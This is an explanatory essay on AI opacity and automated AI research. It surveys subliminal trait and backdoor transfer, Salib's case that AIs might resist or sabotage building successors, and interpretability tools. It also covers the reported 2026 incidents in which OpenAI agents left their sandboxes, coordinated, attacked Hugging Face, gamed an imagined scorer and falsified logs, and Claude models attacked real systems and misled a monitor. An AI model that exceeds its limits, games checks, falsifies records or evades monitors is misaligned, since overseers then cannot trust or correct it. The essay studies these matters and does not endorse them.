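*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) concluded in August that subliminal learning requires identical starting weights. Two months later, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that it does not. Tang and colleagues gave small teacher models a preference for an animal, then trained student models on numbers the teachers generated and control students on numbers from models without the preference. The table shows how many students ended up more likely to name the animal than any control student, and by how much. The first four rows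 use models from the Pythia family.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different model families | 14% | 2.5 points |

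Numbers can therefore carry a preference between unrelated models, but the effect is usually weak. This is somewhat reassuring about new models trained from scratch, but less so about the many models a company may derive from a single base. Ordinary text may carry more than numbers do. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered English text.

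A liking for owls is harmless, but other traits can spread in the same way. In one experiment in *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to as much as 59.8% after training on unrelated data from a more skilful teacher. Students also acquired backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only in response to a trigger. Backdoors are especially hard to detect because a tester who doesn't know the trigger may never see the behaviour.

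Vo and colleagues tested whether a trait would persist through a chain of models. They trained a teacher to name owls whenever someone asked it to choose an animal, then trained ten generations of students, each on filtered numbers generated by the one before. The teacher mentioned owls in every answer. The first generation of students did so in 55.6% of answers and the tenth in 21.1%. The original model, without this training, did not mention them in any of 300 answers.

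The trait persisted but faded, which matters for the argument that flaws accumulate, because a flaw that fades may disappear without anyone finding it. The experiment doesn't show whether this trait would have disappeared. It covered one harmless preference in a small model, and Vo and colleagues chose two of the three chains because the teachers in them produced plenty of usable numbers. Every generation also started from the same base model, which makes transfer easier.

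Their most troubling result is that a black-box test in the wrong setting can miss the trait completely. The researchers had trained each generation with a standard system prompt, an instruction that comes before the user's question. When they removed it, the tenth-generation models did not mention owls in any of 180 answers. Measurements of the models' activations still showed a shift in the teachers' direction, and adding a tenth-generation model's shift to the original model made the original mention owls. This white-box test found the trait, but the researchers had built it from the teachers, so they already knew what to look for.

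Hidden traits can sometimes be detected. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work that recovered a teacher's trait from its training data by searching for a prompt that would explain the data. Another study it cites found that most of the effect comes from rare points where teachers with different traits would have chosen different words, and that leaving those points out of training mostly removed the effect.

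### Who checks the next generation?

AI systems also train other systems by judging the text those systems write. Tang and colleagues tested a method called on-policy distillation, in which the student writes text, the teacher supplies its own probabilities for each next word, and the student adjusts its probabilities towards the teacher's. The animal preference passed to the student this way too, and a few hundred samples produced about 90% of the effect of 20,000. Filtering the text cannot fully prevent this, because the student learns from the teacher's probabilities, which the filter does not change. Developers increasingly use this method after a model's initial training.

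Nobody in these experiments wanted the trait to spread beyond the laboratory, and the teachers did not pass it on deliberately. Chan and colleagues warn of something worse, that misaligned systems could deliberately "poison" the development of their successors. They present this as a risk of weak oversight and do not claim that it has happened. They also say that nobody has yet found a reliable way to use AI systems to oversee other AI systems.

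AI researchers may produce far too much work for people to check themselves. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, imagines 10,000 AI researchers each producing 1,000 tokens a second, or about a trillion tokens a day in total. A thousand people reading full-time would get through about 100 million words a day, roughly one ten-thousandth of that output. If computing power keeps growing at its recent rate and the number of AI researchers grows with it, the share people could read falls to about a millionth by 2030.

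Managers of human researchers don't read everything either, but look at results, sample the work and ask questions. Sampling is good at finding common mistakes but poor at finding a rare flaw, especially one that looks like ordinary work. Lermen also expects the people doing the checking to become complacent once the first few rounds of work turn out well, as people have with other kinds of automation. Chan and colleagues share the worry that people who take less part in AI research will lose the expertise to check it.

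The earlier calculation of how flaws accumulate used an invented risk of 5% per generation. If the chance that a serious flaw escapes notice were only 2% per generation, also an invented figure, the chance of at least one hidden flaw over 20 generations would still be 33% (1 − 0.98²⁰), assuming the generations are independent and nobody later repairs a flaw.

Neither assumption is very realistic. As before, the risk would level off if developers repaired flaws, and it could also level off if flaws faded on their own. Independence fails if developers use the same faulty test every time. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the test has a blind spot. If it does, each generation has a 20% chance of a hidden flaw, and if it doesn't, the chance is zero. The average is still 2% per generation, but the chance of at least one flaw in 20 generations falls to about 10%. In those 10% of cases, though,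 flaws would keep appearing and developers would keep approving the flawed systems.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, depicts several of these problems happening together. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* calls it "a fictional but supposedly realistic portrayal" of an intelligence explosion that ends humanity. An American company uses AI agents to speed up its own research. The turning point comes when the agents switch from reasoning in text to latent reasoning, which makes them more capable but leaves the company unable to read how they reach their conclusions. A later generation is misaligned and tries to design a successor that will serve its own aims instead of the company's. In one ending, the company carries on and people lose control. In the other, it slows down and returns to models that reason in readable text.

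This story illustrates one way opacity and speed could reinforce each other, though it isn't evidence that any of it will happen. *What is neuralese?* explains that a stream of numbers can carry much more information from one reasoning step to the next than words can, so latent reasoning could in theory be more efficient. If it is, a company in a race has a reason to give up readable text. Lermen points out that an automated researcher might make the same choice if its only instruction were to make the next model more capable and efficient.

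### Would an AI build a successor it could not verify?

The law professor Peter Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that opacity could make an intelligence explosion less likely. People worry about systems more capable than themselves because those systems may have conflicting aims. Salib argues that an AI system with its own aims would have the same reason to avoid building a more capable successor. He uses words like "want" and "fear" as metaphors for how such a system would act.

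Salib argues that an AI system may not pass on its own goals by training its successor on the objective its developers used, because a trained system often learns to pursue something slightly different from its objective. In one experiment, developers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a virtual world where keys were scarce. When they later gave it twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys, even though half were useless.

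Salib applies this to an imaginary AI that developers reward for making paperclips. The AI might learn to pursue bending metal into the right shape. If it trained a more capable successor with the same reward, the successor might discover that casting paperclips was more efficient and learn to pursue casting instead. The successor would make more paperclips, but by the first AI's standards it would be a failure and a rival. To pass on its real aim, the first AI would have to find that aim among billions of weights, which is the same interpretability problem that people face.

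Whether an AI would hold back depends on the order in which it gained three abilities: recognising this danger, building a better system, and aligning that system with its own aims. An AI that recognised the danger before it could solve alignment would pause, whereas one that solved alignment first could go ahead at once. Salib thinks recognising the danger is the easiest of the three and alignment the hardest, so he predicts that progress will plateau for a time around human level, "at least if AIs have their way".

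That condition is a serious weakness, because developers currently decide whether to build the next model. An AI that did not want a successor would have to refuse to help or deliberately do the work badly, and developers would probably treat either as a fault and train it away. Salib argues that AI systems could resist collectively, citing game theory research suggesting that they may cooperate more easily than people do. But AI systems secretly coordinating against their developers would itself be a loss of control, even if it slowed progress.

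Some improvements also carry little risk of changing a system's aims. The Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its SWE-bench score while the model's weights stayed the same. An AI could similarly use better tools, run on faster chips or make copies of itself. Salib replies that copies could become rivals if each one valued only its own output, and that building better hardware would take many physical steps that people might notice. These points are reasonable for a lone AI trying to improve itself in secret, but they matter less inside an AI company, which already has the chips and intends to run many copies.

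An AI might also take the risk knowingly. If its developers were going to replace it within months anyway, it might prefer a successor that shared most of its aims to one that shared none. Developers and rival companies could put an AI in the position Salib thinks people are in, where they race ahead because the alternative looks worse.

Opacity would also stop holding back self-improvement in the most dangerous case, where an AI has learned to align its successors with itself. That AI would no longer have a reason to hesitate before building them, and their alignment with it would not make them safe for people. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, part of Yudkowsky and Soares's online supplement, suggests that an AI might learn to edit its own weights, or design a more comprehensible kind of AI that could understand itself. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems that can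 improve themselves to do so, because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal.

How reassuring Salib's argument is depends on how hard alignment is. If training usually produces systems with roughly the intended aims, an AI could expect its successor to share its aims, so it would have little reason to hold back, but people would also have less to fear. If alignment is very hard, an AI would have more reason to hold back, but people would be in more danger. Today's models already write most of the code at the companies building their successors, which shows that AI research can become highly automated before any system has stable aims of its own and understands the danger. Salib's argument concerns only systems that do, so this doesn't refute it.

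### Could understanding AI speed it up?

If opacity makes AI harder to improve, interpretability research could help people make AI more capable. Nate Soares warned of this in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), though he supported the research. He guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would advance capabilities, but expected that, if it ever succeeded enough to matter for safety, it would come across serious capability improvements first. He wanted researchers to stop publishing their findings before that happened and share them only with people who promised not to use them to advance capabilities.

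When Soares wrote, there was little evidence that interpretability research improved models. One reader, replying to the post, knew of only two papers in which it had improved language models, both from the same laboratory. Another said the field had no record of leading to improvements of any kind. The first reader added that this could change as models became more expensive, because it would be harder to make progress by tinkering.

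Understanding a model has led to better performance in small cases, such as Transluce's correction of a model that said 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Controlled experiments by He, which did not look inside models, also suggest that knowing the cause of a failure helps. Two small models revised their own instructions after seeing either a particular failure or a different one of the same type. One model fixed the particular failure 20 percentage points more often when it had seen that failure instead of the different one. The second model's 7-point gain could have been chance. Improvements carried over to new questions mainly when the failures had an identifiable cause that the model could repair.

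However, much of the progress in AI has come from methods that don't require understanding how a model works internally. Developers have used more computing power, better data and rewards for correct answers, and the Darwin Gödel Machine improved by testing its own edits. A company that stopped all interpretability research would still have these methods. Secrecy about interpretability research would therefore do little to prevent an explosion, unless interpretability became much more useful for building AI than these examples suggest.

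Secrecy could also make interpretability worse. Another of Soares's readers pointed out that software tools improve because thousands of people use them, report faults and make small changes. The reader would accept AI capabilities arriving six months earlier over five years if everyone could then inspect their models fairly easily, and did. The trade is attractive only if people get the tools before they need them. Six months is a small part of five years, but it could be a large part of the time available once AI systems were building their own successors.

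## What did the AI agent incidents of 2026 show?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each had to explain why their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers. Neither company could describe the internal mechanisms of the models involved, so investigators worked mainly from what the agents had written and done. Their findings support both the view that opacity is dangerous and the view that developers can manage without a full explanation of their models.

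### The attack on Hugging Face

On 7 July 2026, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether AI can exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. Each task required the agent to use one particular flaw, but the test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks cannot be solved that way.

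*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of what the agents did. On the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task found a way to leave messages where other agents would see them. About 1,200 agents joined this improvised message board over the next five days and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents obtained login credentials, some internal data and four private collections of code.

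About 95% of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and disclosed a security incident three days later. OpenAI contacted the company on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, a security tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems, which agents had also broken into. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI therefore learned a week after the attack ended that its agents were probably responsible.

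OpenAI had received earlier warnings. Agents had been leaving one another notes since May, and an internal team noticed this, along with forbidden internet access, around 26 May. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to agents taking ExploitGym and decided they did not need to stop the test. On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. It repaired the service and resumed testing two days later. According to OpenAI, its incident-response leaders had not recognised how significant the agents' communication was.

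### What the agents wrote about their reasons

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw chains of thought. OpenAI had blocked access to the research model, so they could not run it and had to rely on the text it had produced.

That text revealed a motive that would have been hard to guess from the break-in. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject such answers. They attacked Hugging Face largely to find out how this scorer worked. OpenAI was not using such a scorer, so the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting the answers they already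 had.

An AI classifier examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 21 wanted to help other agents, though the investigators did not have time to check these figures closely. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Between three and six agents considered alerting a person, but none did.

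In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, the agents also falsified part of the log of their actions, again to deceive the scorer they imagined. All the cases the investigators found were small tests. The agents showed no interest in altering their chains of thought, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read those too. Wijk and colleagues suggest that this may be because OpenAI tries not to train on the chain of thought, so the models may not have learned to account for a scorer reading it.

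Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read. If the transcripts averaged two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, one person reading 100,000 words a day would need more than 50 years to read them all. The three relied instead on AI agents that were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. An early search for deception missed the falsified logs.

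The investigation was also limited in scope, because OpenAI and the investigators agreed not to examine how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The chains of thought could show an agent's reasons for joining the attack, but not why training had produced a model that would accept them.

### Anthropic's change of mind

Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July and a fourth in September. All four happened during cybersecurity exercises built by the same outside partner. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected. Claude worked alone in every case and did not try to hide what it had done.

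| Model | What it did | What its reasoning called the target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software and entered a security company's database | Part of a simulation |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system | Part of a simulation, until it recognised a real company |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Downloaded user data from a real company and deleted an account | Real, but part of the exercise |
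| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took control of an outsider's machine and read personal information | Part of the exercise |

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude seemed to have attacked real systems believing they were simulated. In September, the company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now thought Claude had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

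Anthropic based this partly on experiments that tested the model's behaviour without looking inside it. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of each action from the incident, one at a time and without context. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised signs of a real system in about 1% of its actions.

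Researchers also replayed the incident from just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the malicious software. When they added signs that the internet was real, the share of replays in which its output described the internet as real or possibly real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays, the same as before. It gave up its original plan only when they added an unambiguous statement that the target was on the public internet.

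More encouragingly, the internal research model stopped its attack when it recognised a real company. But when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within 200 actions about 68% of the time (1 − 0.945²⁰). If its decisions were closely linked, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is more likely.

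### What white-box methods added

Anthropic also compared Mythos 5's reasoning with its activations, using a tool that translates activations into text. In 234 actions, Mythos 5 explicitly described its environment as simulated. For 44 of these (19%), the translated activations indicated that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding text did. In one example, Mythos 5 wrote that it was at a simulated payment page, while the translation described a real one.

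A second tool looked for traces of words such as "probably" and "perhaps". It found them at 11.6% of the positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar text. The difference is small, and the translation tool can produce false output. Anthropic judged the white-box results inconclusive by themselves, but weak evidence that Mythos 5's statements did not fully reflect its internal state.

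The translation tool also described some of Mythos 5's answers to researchers as attempts to justify continuing. Anthropic notes that the tool may just have been describing the text, since Mythos 5 did argue in these answers that the environment was simulated.

The white-box evidence therefore supported the same conclusion as the other experiments but did not settle the question. Anthropic still trusts chains of thought and answers to follow-up questions more than the newer methods, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. But Anthropic had reached its mistaken conclusion in July by relying on the chain of thought.

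The chain of thought also misled one of Anthropic's automated monitors into classifying Mythos 5's activity as harmless, so the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. When Anthropic removed the reasoning from the transcript, the monitor flagged about 50%. Hiding the reasoning is not a general solution, because the same monitor would probably have missed the internal research model's attack if that model had not written about the harm it was causing.

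### How far opacity was to blame

The writer Venkatesh Rao describes two interpretations of the Hugging Face attack. Some see the beginnings of a machine civilisation, in which agents formed institutions and sacrificed themselves for a collective. Others see an ordinary security failure caused by weak isolation and excessive privileges. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* took the alarmed view and suggested that people should perhaps listen to the AI industry's own calls for a slowdown.

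Neither company predicted these events, which is the most important fact for people worried about opacity. Anthropic says its pre-release checks did not reveal misalignment this severe, and it has not found a single root cause. It had never tested Claude on a cybersecurity exercise that could not be solved within its rules and that gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real.

OpenAI's agents tended to respect the limit on tricking people that Pachocki noted. In one case that Wijk and colleagues describe, an agent that had gained access to an email account considered asking a dataset's owner for access. It asked the other agents for permission, and one vetoed the idea as social engineering (tricking people to get into a system). The first agent dropped the plan, but the agents continued the break-in. A few agents did give malicious changes harmless-sounding descriptions that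 could have misled people. Nobody has explained why this limit mostly held when others did not.

Still, better security would have prevented much of the harm even if the models had remained just as opaque. OpenAI did not need to understand its model's mechanisms to act on the warnings of May, June and early July. Anthropic believes that disconnecting the exercises from the internet would have prevented all four incidents, and it could have done that without understanding how Claude works.

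Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack and tested eight of its released models, none of which attacked. It then tested a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained in ways that encouraged cheating for higher scores, and that version attacked in 38% of runs. This suggests that rewarding a model for cheating can make such attacks more likely. Researchers could learn this from ordinary experiments, without knowing how the cheating model worked inside.

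Similar experiments helped Anthropic identify a likely mistake in training Mythos 5. Anthropic had trained one version with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting failure when a task was impossible, and another without them. It released the version trained without the exercises, partly because employees found it more usable. Anthropic later trained a new version with a wider range of these exercises. The new version scored 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

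Newer models also behaved better in a simulated version of the exercises. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models caused severe harm only in runs where their output had described the environment as simulated, which this time was true. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the results imply for real systems.

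Readable reasoning and ordinary experiments explained much about the incidents, but mostly after the harm was done. This is some evidence for the premise that developers cannot fully predict what opaque systems will do. It is weaker evidence that they need to understand a model's mechanisms to do better, because both companies missed simpler precautions.

### What the incidents mean for automated AI research

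None of this was an intelligence explosion, because the agents were trying to pass a test and did not design or train a better model. People also did not lose control in the strict sense. Most of the agents on the message board stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators do not know, and Hugging Face shut out the others the next day. One of the remaining agents assumed that the service was overloaded and wrote that it would wait. OpenAI later shut down the research model.

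The attack shows that large groups of agents can organise technical work for days without human direction. The agents assigned tasks, shared tools and adopted a system of digital signatures after one agent accidentally impersonated another. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing. Wijk and colleagues believe that the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability could not have reached.

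This is modest evidence against Naam's doubts about large numbers of agents working in parallel. But the agents did not find a general way to fool the scorer during the period the investigators studied, and they sometimes duplicated or disrupted one another's work. Breaking into computers also gives quick feedback on whether an attempt worked, while much AI research does not give such quick feedback.

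The agents' attempts to cheat are more worrying for automated AI research, because a company that relies on AI systems to do research has to judge their work by some measure of success. OpenAI's agents put much of their effort into cheating on such a measure, and some learned to falsify the logs that people would use to check them. If AI systems falsified experimental results in the same way, the company could mistake those results for progress and build its next model on them.

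One model's actions also helped a different model misbehave. On 19 July, agents running another of OpenAI's internal models found material that the earlier agents had left on the company's computers and used it to regain administrator access. The second model therefore did not need to inherit a flaw through training.

Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the research model might have influenced released models, for example by generating training data for them. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped training and running the research model and the models derived from it.

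## How much can researchers now see inside a model?

White-box tools, which examine a model's internals, are much better than they were two years ago. Researchers can often tell which concepts a model is using at a given moment, and can swap one concept for another and watch the answer change. But they cannot explain most of what a model does or show that it has no hidden aim. When Anthropic investigated its agents' break-ins, its white-box tools gave only weak evidence that Mythos 5's statements did not match its activations. The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both stopped treating a full explanation of their models as the main goal.

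### Probes and steering

The simplest white-box tool is a probe, a small formula that detects one property in a model's activations. To build a probe for harmful requests, researchers record a model's list of activations, h, as it processes each of a set of requests labelled harmful or harmless. They then find weights w and a constant b that make the score w·h + b high for the harmful requests and low for the others. Scoring a new request takes very little computation, so a company can run probes constantly.

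A probe usually outputs a single number or word, as *LatentQA* points out, so it can detect only what someone chose to look for. It may also learn to detect something slightly different, such as rudeness instead of harmfulness if most of the harmful training examples are rude. Even an accurate probe shows only that the activations contain the information, and the model may not be using it.

Probes also go out of date as a model is trained further. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, continued training small models and found that the performance of probes fitted earlier fell almost to chance within 1,500 steps. The models still contained the information, and a simple linear correction restored the probes. But a company whose AI systems kept retraining its models would have to recalibrate its probes just as often.

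Steering changes a model's activations instead of reading them. Researchers find a direction v that represents a concept and replace the activation h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. Amodei describes how Anthropic strengthened the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge in one version of Claude, which then brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Steering can show that a direction affects behaviour and isn't just correlated with it. However, a large α can push a model into a state it would never reach by itself, and its behaviour there may reveal little about how it normally works.

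### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to find concepts they did not know to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rebuilds each activation from a large stock of directions, called features:

ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a feature's direction, and each f measures how active that feature is. Training minimises |h − ĥ|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …), which penalises both inaccurate copies and the use of many features at once. Thousands of numbers might then reduce to a strongly active "Texas" feature and a weakly active "capital city" feature.

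Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, including one for "genres of music that express discontent". If the model contains a billion concepts, 30 million features would be about 3% of them.

To name one of the autoencoder's features, a person or another AI model has to look at the passages where the feature is most active and guess what they have in common. Researchers then check how well the name predicts the feature's activity in other passages. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, note that this check cannot distinguish what a feature does from something that merely tends to occur alongside it.

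Autoencoders also lose information. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in an online post that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a language model made it predict text about as badly as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results from using sparse autoencoders to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request missing from the training examples. Probes on the model's raw activations did better than probes on the autoencoder's features, and the feature-based probes did particularly badly on the unfamiliar requests. The team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The features might still help researchers discover things they aren't already looking for, but a simpler tool may work better when they know what they want to find. Anthropic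 has kept developing the method, and its *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) presented a new version.

Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire thinks researchers may not need autoencoders at all. Researchers usually use them because a single neuron seems to respond to several unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who helped establish that view, argues that it rested mostly on weak tools and badly designed early networks. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a newer language model, about 90% of neuron responses had one main function, another 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained.

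Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. If the hypothesis holds up, researchers could study networks directly, which would remove one source of error. They would still have to work out how the neurons combine to produce an answer.

### Circuit tracing

Researchers use circuit tracing to try to follow how features inside a model combine. They train a replacement model that imitates the original but has components they can inspect. For a particular question, they draw a graph of which features contributed to which others. When researchers at Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed a "Texas" feature becoming active before the answer "Austin".

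The graph was a hypothesis, so the researchers tested it by suppressing "Texas" in the original model and putting "California" in its place. The model then answered "Sacramento". The swap would probably not have had that effect if the graph had been wrong about the role of "Texas".

Šekrst and Geld consider this the best standard available, but warn that the graph describes the replacement model rather than the original. Two systems can give the same answers by different methods, as people and the clock network do when they add hours. Testing the original model reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the features still come from the replacement. Each graph also takes a lot of human work, while a commercial model answers vast numbers of questions. In 2025, Amodei wrote that researchers had traced only a small number of circuits by hand and that a model probably contained millions.

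### Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders

Newer tools describe activations in words. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations and answers questions about them, such as whether the model is aware of being tested. Researchers train it on examples where they know the answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) found that rewording a question could change an oracle's test scores by ten points in either direction. Oracles also invented explanations. When asked about a response on electronic locks, one produced an irrelevant theory about memorable brand names.

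The question itself can prompt such guesses. If a researcher asks whether a model represented the user as Russian, the oracle may give a plausible answer without finding anything in the activations. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, avoid that problem because they don't take a question as input.

An NLA uses two modified copies of the model under study. One copy turns an activation into a short description. The other sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards both for making the rebuilt activation closer to the original. Researchers measure success as

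1 − (average squared error ÷ average squared error from always guessing the mean activation)

A score of 0 means the descriptions are no more useful than making the same guess every time, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A description can score well on this measure without being readable or true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began by training both copies on summaries written by Claude, and penalised the NLA for moving too far from that style. In some early experiments without the summaries, the text became garbled while the score kept rising.

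The descriptions have nevertheless led researchers to real faults. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA's text showed that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to suspect, and then find, training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. With an oracle, they would probably not have known what question to ask to discover this.

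Researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum with the answer 491 and rigged its calculator to return 492. The model answered 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's text suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the calculator, and circuit tracing confirmed this.

But NLAs often make false claims about the text a model has read. They tend to get the general subject right and the details wrong, so Anthropic's researchers look for themes and give more weight to claims that recur at several points. Dingeto tested this weakness in an NLA for another company's model by replacing 1,517 specific claims with false ones, one at a time. Only about 2% of the changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. That figure is a lower bound, because the test can miss claims that matter. Still, the result shows that a description can score well with most of its details wrong.

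Dingeto also trained small NLAs on artificial data where the correct description was known. In all five standard runs, the two copies developed private codes, in which false wording helped the second copy rebuild the activation. Anthropic looked for such codes by paraphrasing its NLAs' descriptions and translating them into French, which lowered the scores only slightly. This is good evidence that the scores do not depend on exact wording, though the descriptions could still be wrong.

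Šekrst and Geld make the more general criticism that a description can identify an activation without explaining what it does. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, propose a method that is easier to check. Their system tries to reconstruct the text behind an activation, and a separate model then answers questions using only that reconstruction. People can read the reconstruction and see where an answer came from. The system recovered the gist of the text up to 17.1 percentage points more often than the best alternative they tested, and the details up to 9.3 points more often.

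Compute is another limit. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, so covering each token of a 10,000-token transcript at just one layer would take five million tokens. At that rate, a two-million-token transcript from one of OpenAI's agents would take a billion, so researchers have to choose which parts to examine and may choose the wrong ones.

### The Jacobian lens

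In July 2026, Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, a way to get words out of activations that takes less computation. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) explains how it works. For each layer, researchers calculate how a small change in the activations would affect the model's final layer, both at that point in the text and later. They average these effects over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J. Multiplying an activation by J, and then applying the model's usual conversion from numbers to words, gives a ranked list of words the model is disposed to say. The researchers average over many prompts because they want to find concepts the model could talk about in many contexts, even if it does not mention them in this one.

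In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Claude answered eight without writing "spider", but "spider" appeared in the lens. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered six. In another experiment, they asked about a country's capital, language, continent and currency, and the same replacement of "France" with "China" changed all four answers to the correct ones for China.

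The lens can represent only concepts that fit in a single token, and its results for roughly the first third of a model's layers are mostly noise. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (October 2026) describes an improved version, the J++ lens, that discards some of the noisiest data.

A list of words can also be ambiguous. "Fake" appeared both when Claude read search results that an auditor had fabricated and when Claude was inventing a software flaw after failing to find a real one. Researchers needed the surrounding text to tell whether Claude was detecting deception or engaging in it.

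### Searching a model for a hidden objective

The best-known test of whether such tools can find misalignment is an auditing game that Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran in 2025. They trained a version of Claude Haiku to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They used invented research documents to teach it about 52 preferences that reward models supposedly shared, such as liking chocolate in recipes and disliking advice to see a doctor. They then trained it to act on 47 of these preferences and conceal its reasons.

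Four teams then tried to find out what was wrong with the model without knowing how Marks and colleagues had trained it. Three teams could examine its weights and training data, and all three discovered the hidden objective. The fourth could only send the model questions and read its answers, and it failed. Amodei reports that some of the successful teams used interpretability tools productively. But those teams also had the training data, which included the invented documents, so the game did not show how much the tools had helped.

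In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues separated the effect of interpretability tools from that of access to the training data, using AI agents instead of human teams. Each agent could talk to the model, and some could also use natural language autoencoders (NLAs), sparse autoencoders or a search of the training data. Agents with NLAs found the model's underlying motive in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing the training data. Agents without NLAs succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the motive that connected them.

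This is a clear gain from a white-box method, though most attempts still failed. If each attempt had an independent 13% chance of success, ten attempts would find the motive at least once about 75% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁰). An auditor would still have to work out which of the ten reports was right. In the experiment, the researchers could grade the reports because they knew the answer.

Earlier work also helped the researchers choose where to look. They trained the NLA on a layer just before the middle of the model, where that work had found a feature for reward-model bias. The output of an NLA trained on a later layer mentioned particular preferences but not reward models. Auditors examining a new model would not know the right layer in advance.

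Training data was more useful than NLAs when agents knew where to search. Agents that could search only the initial training documents often looked for "reward model" and found the invented research almost immediately. Adding NLAs did not improve their results. But a real model's flaw may not come from any particular document, and Anthropic's result matters mainly for such cases.

### What happens when a model does not suspect a test

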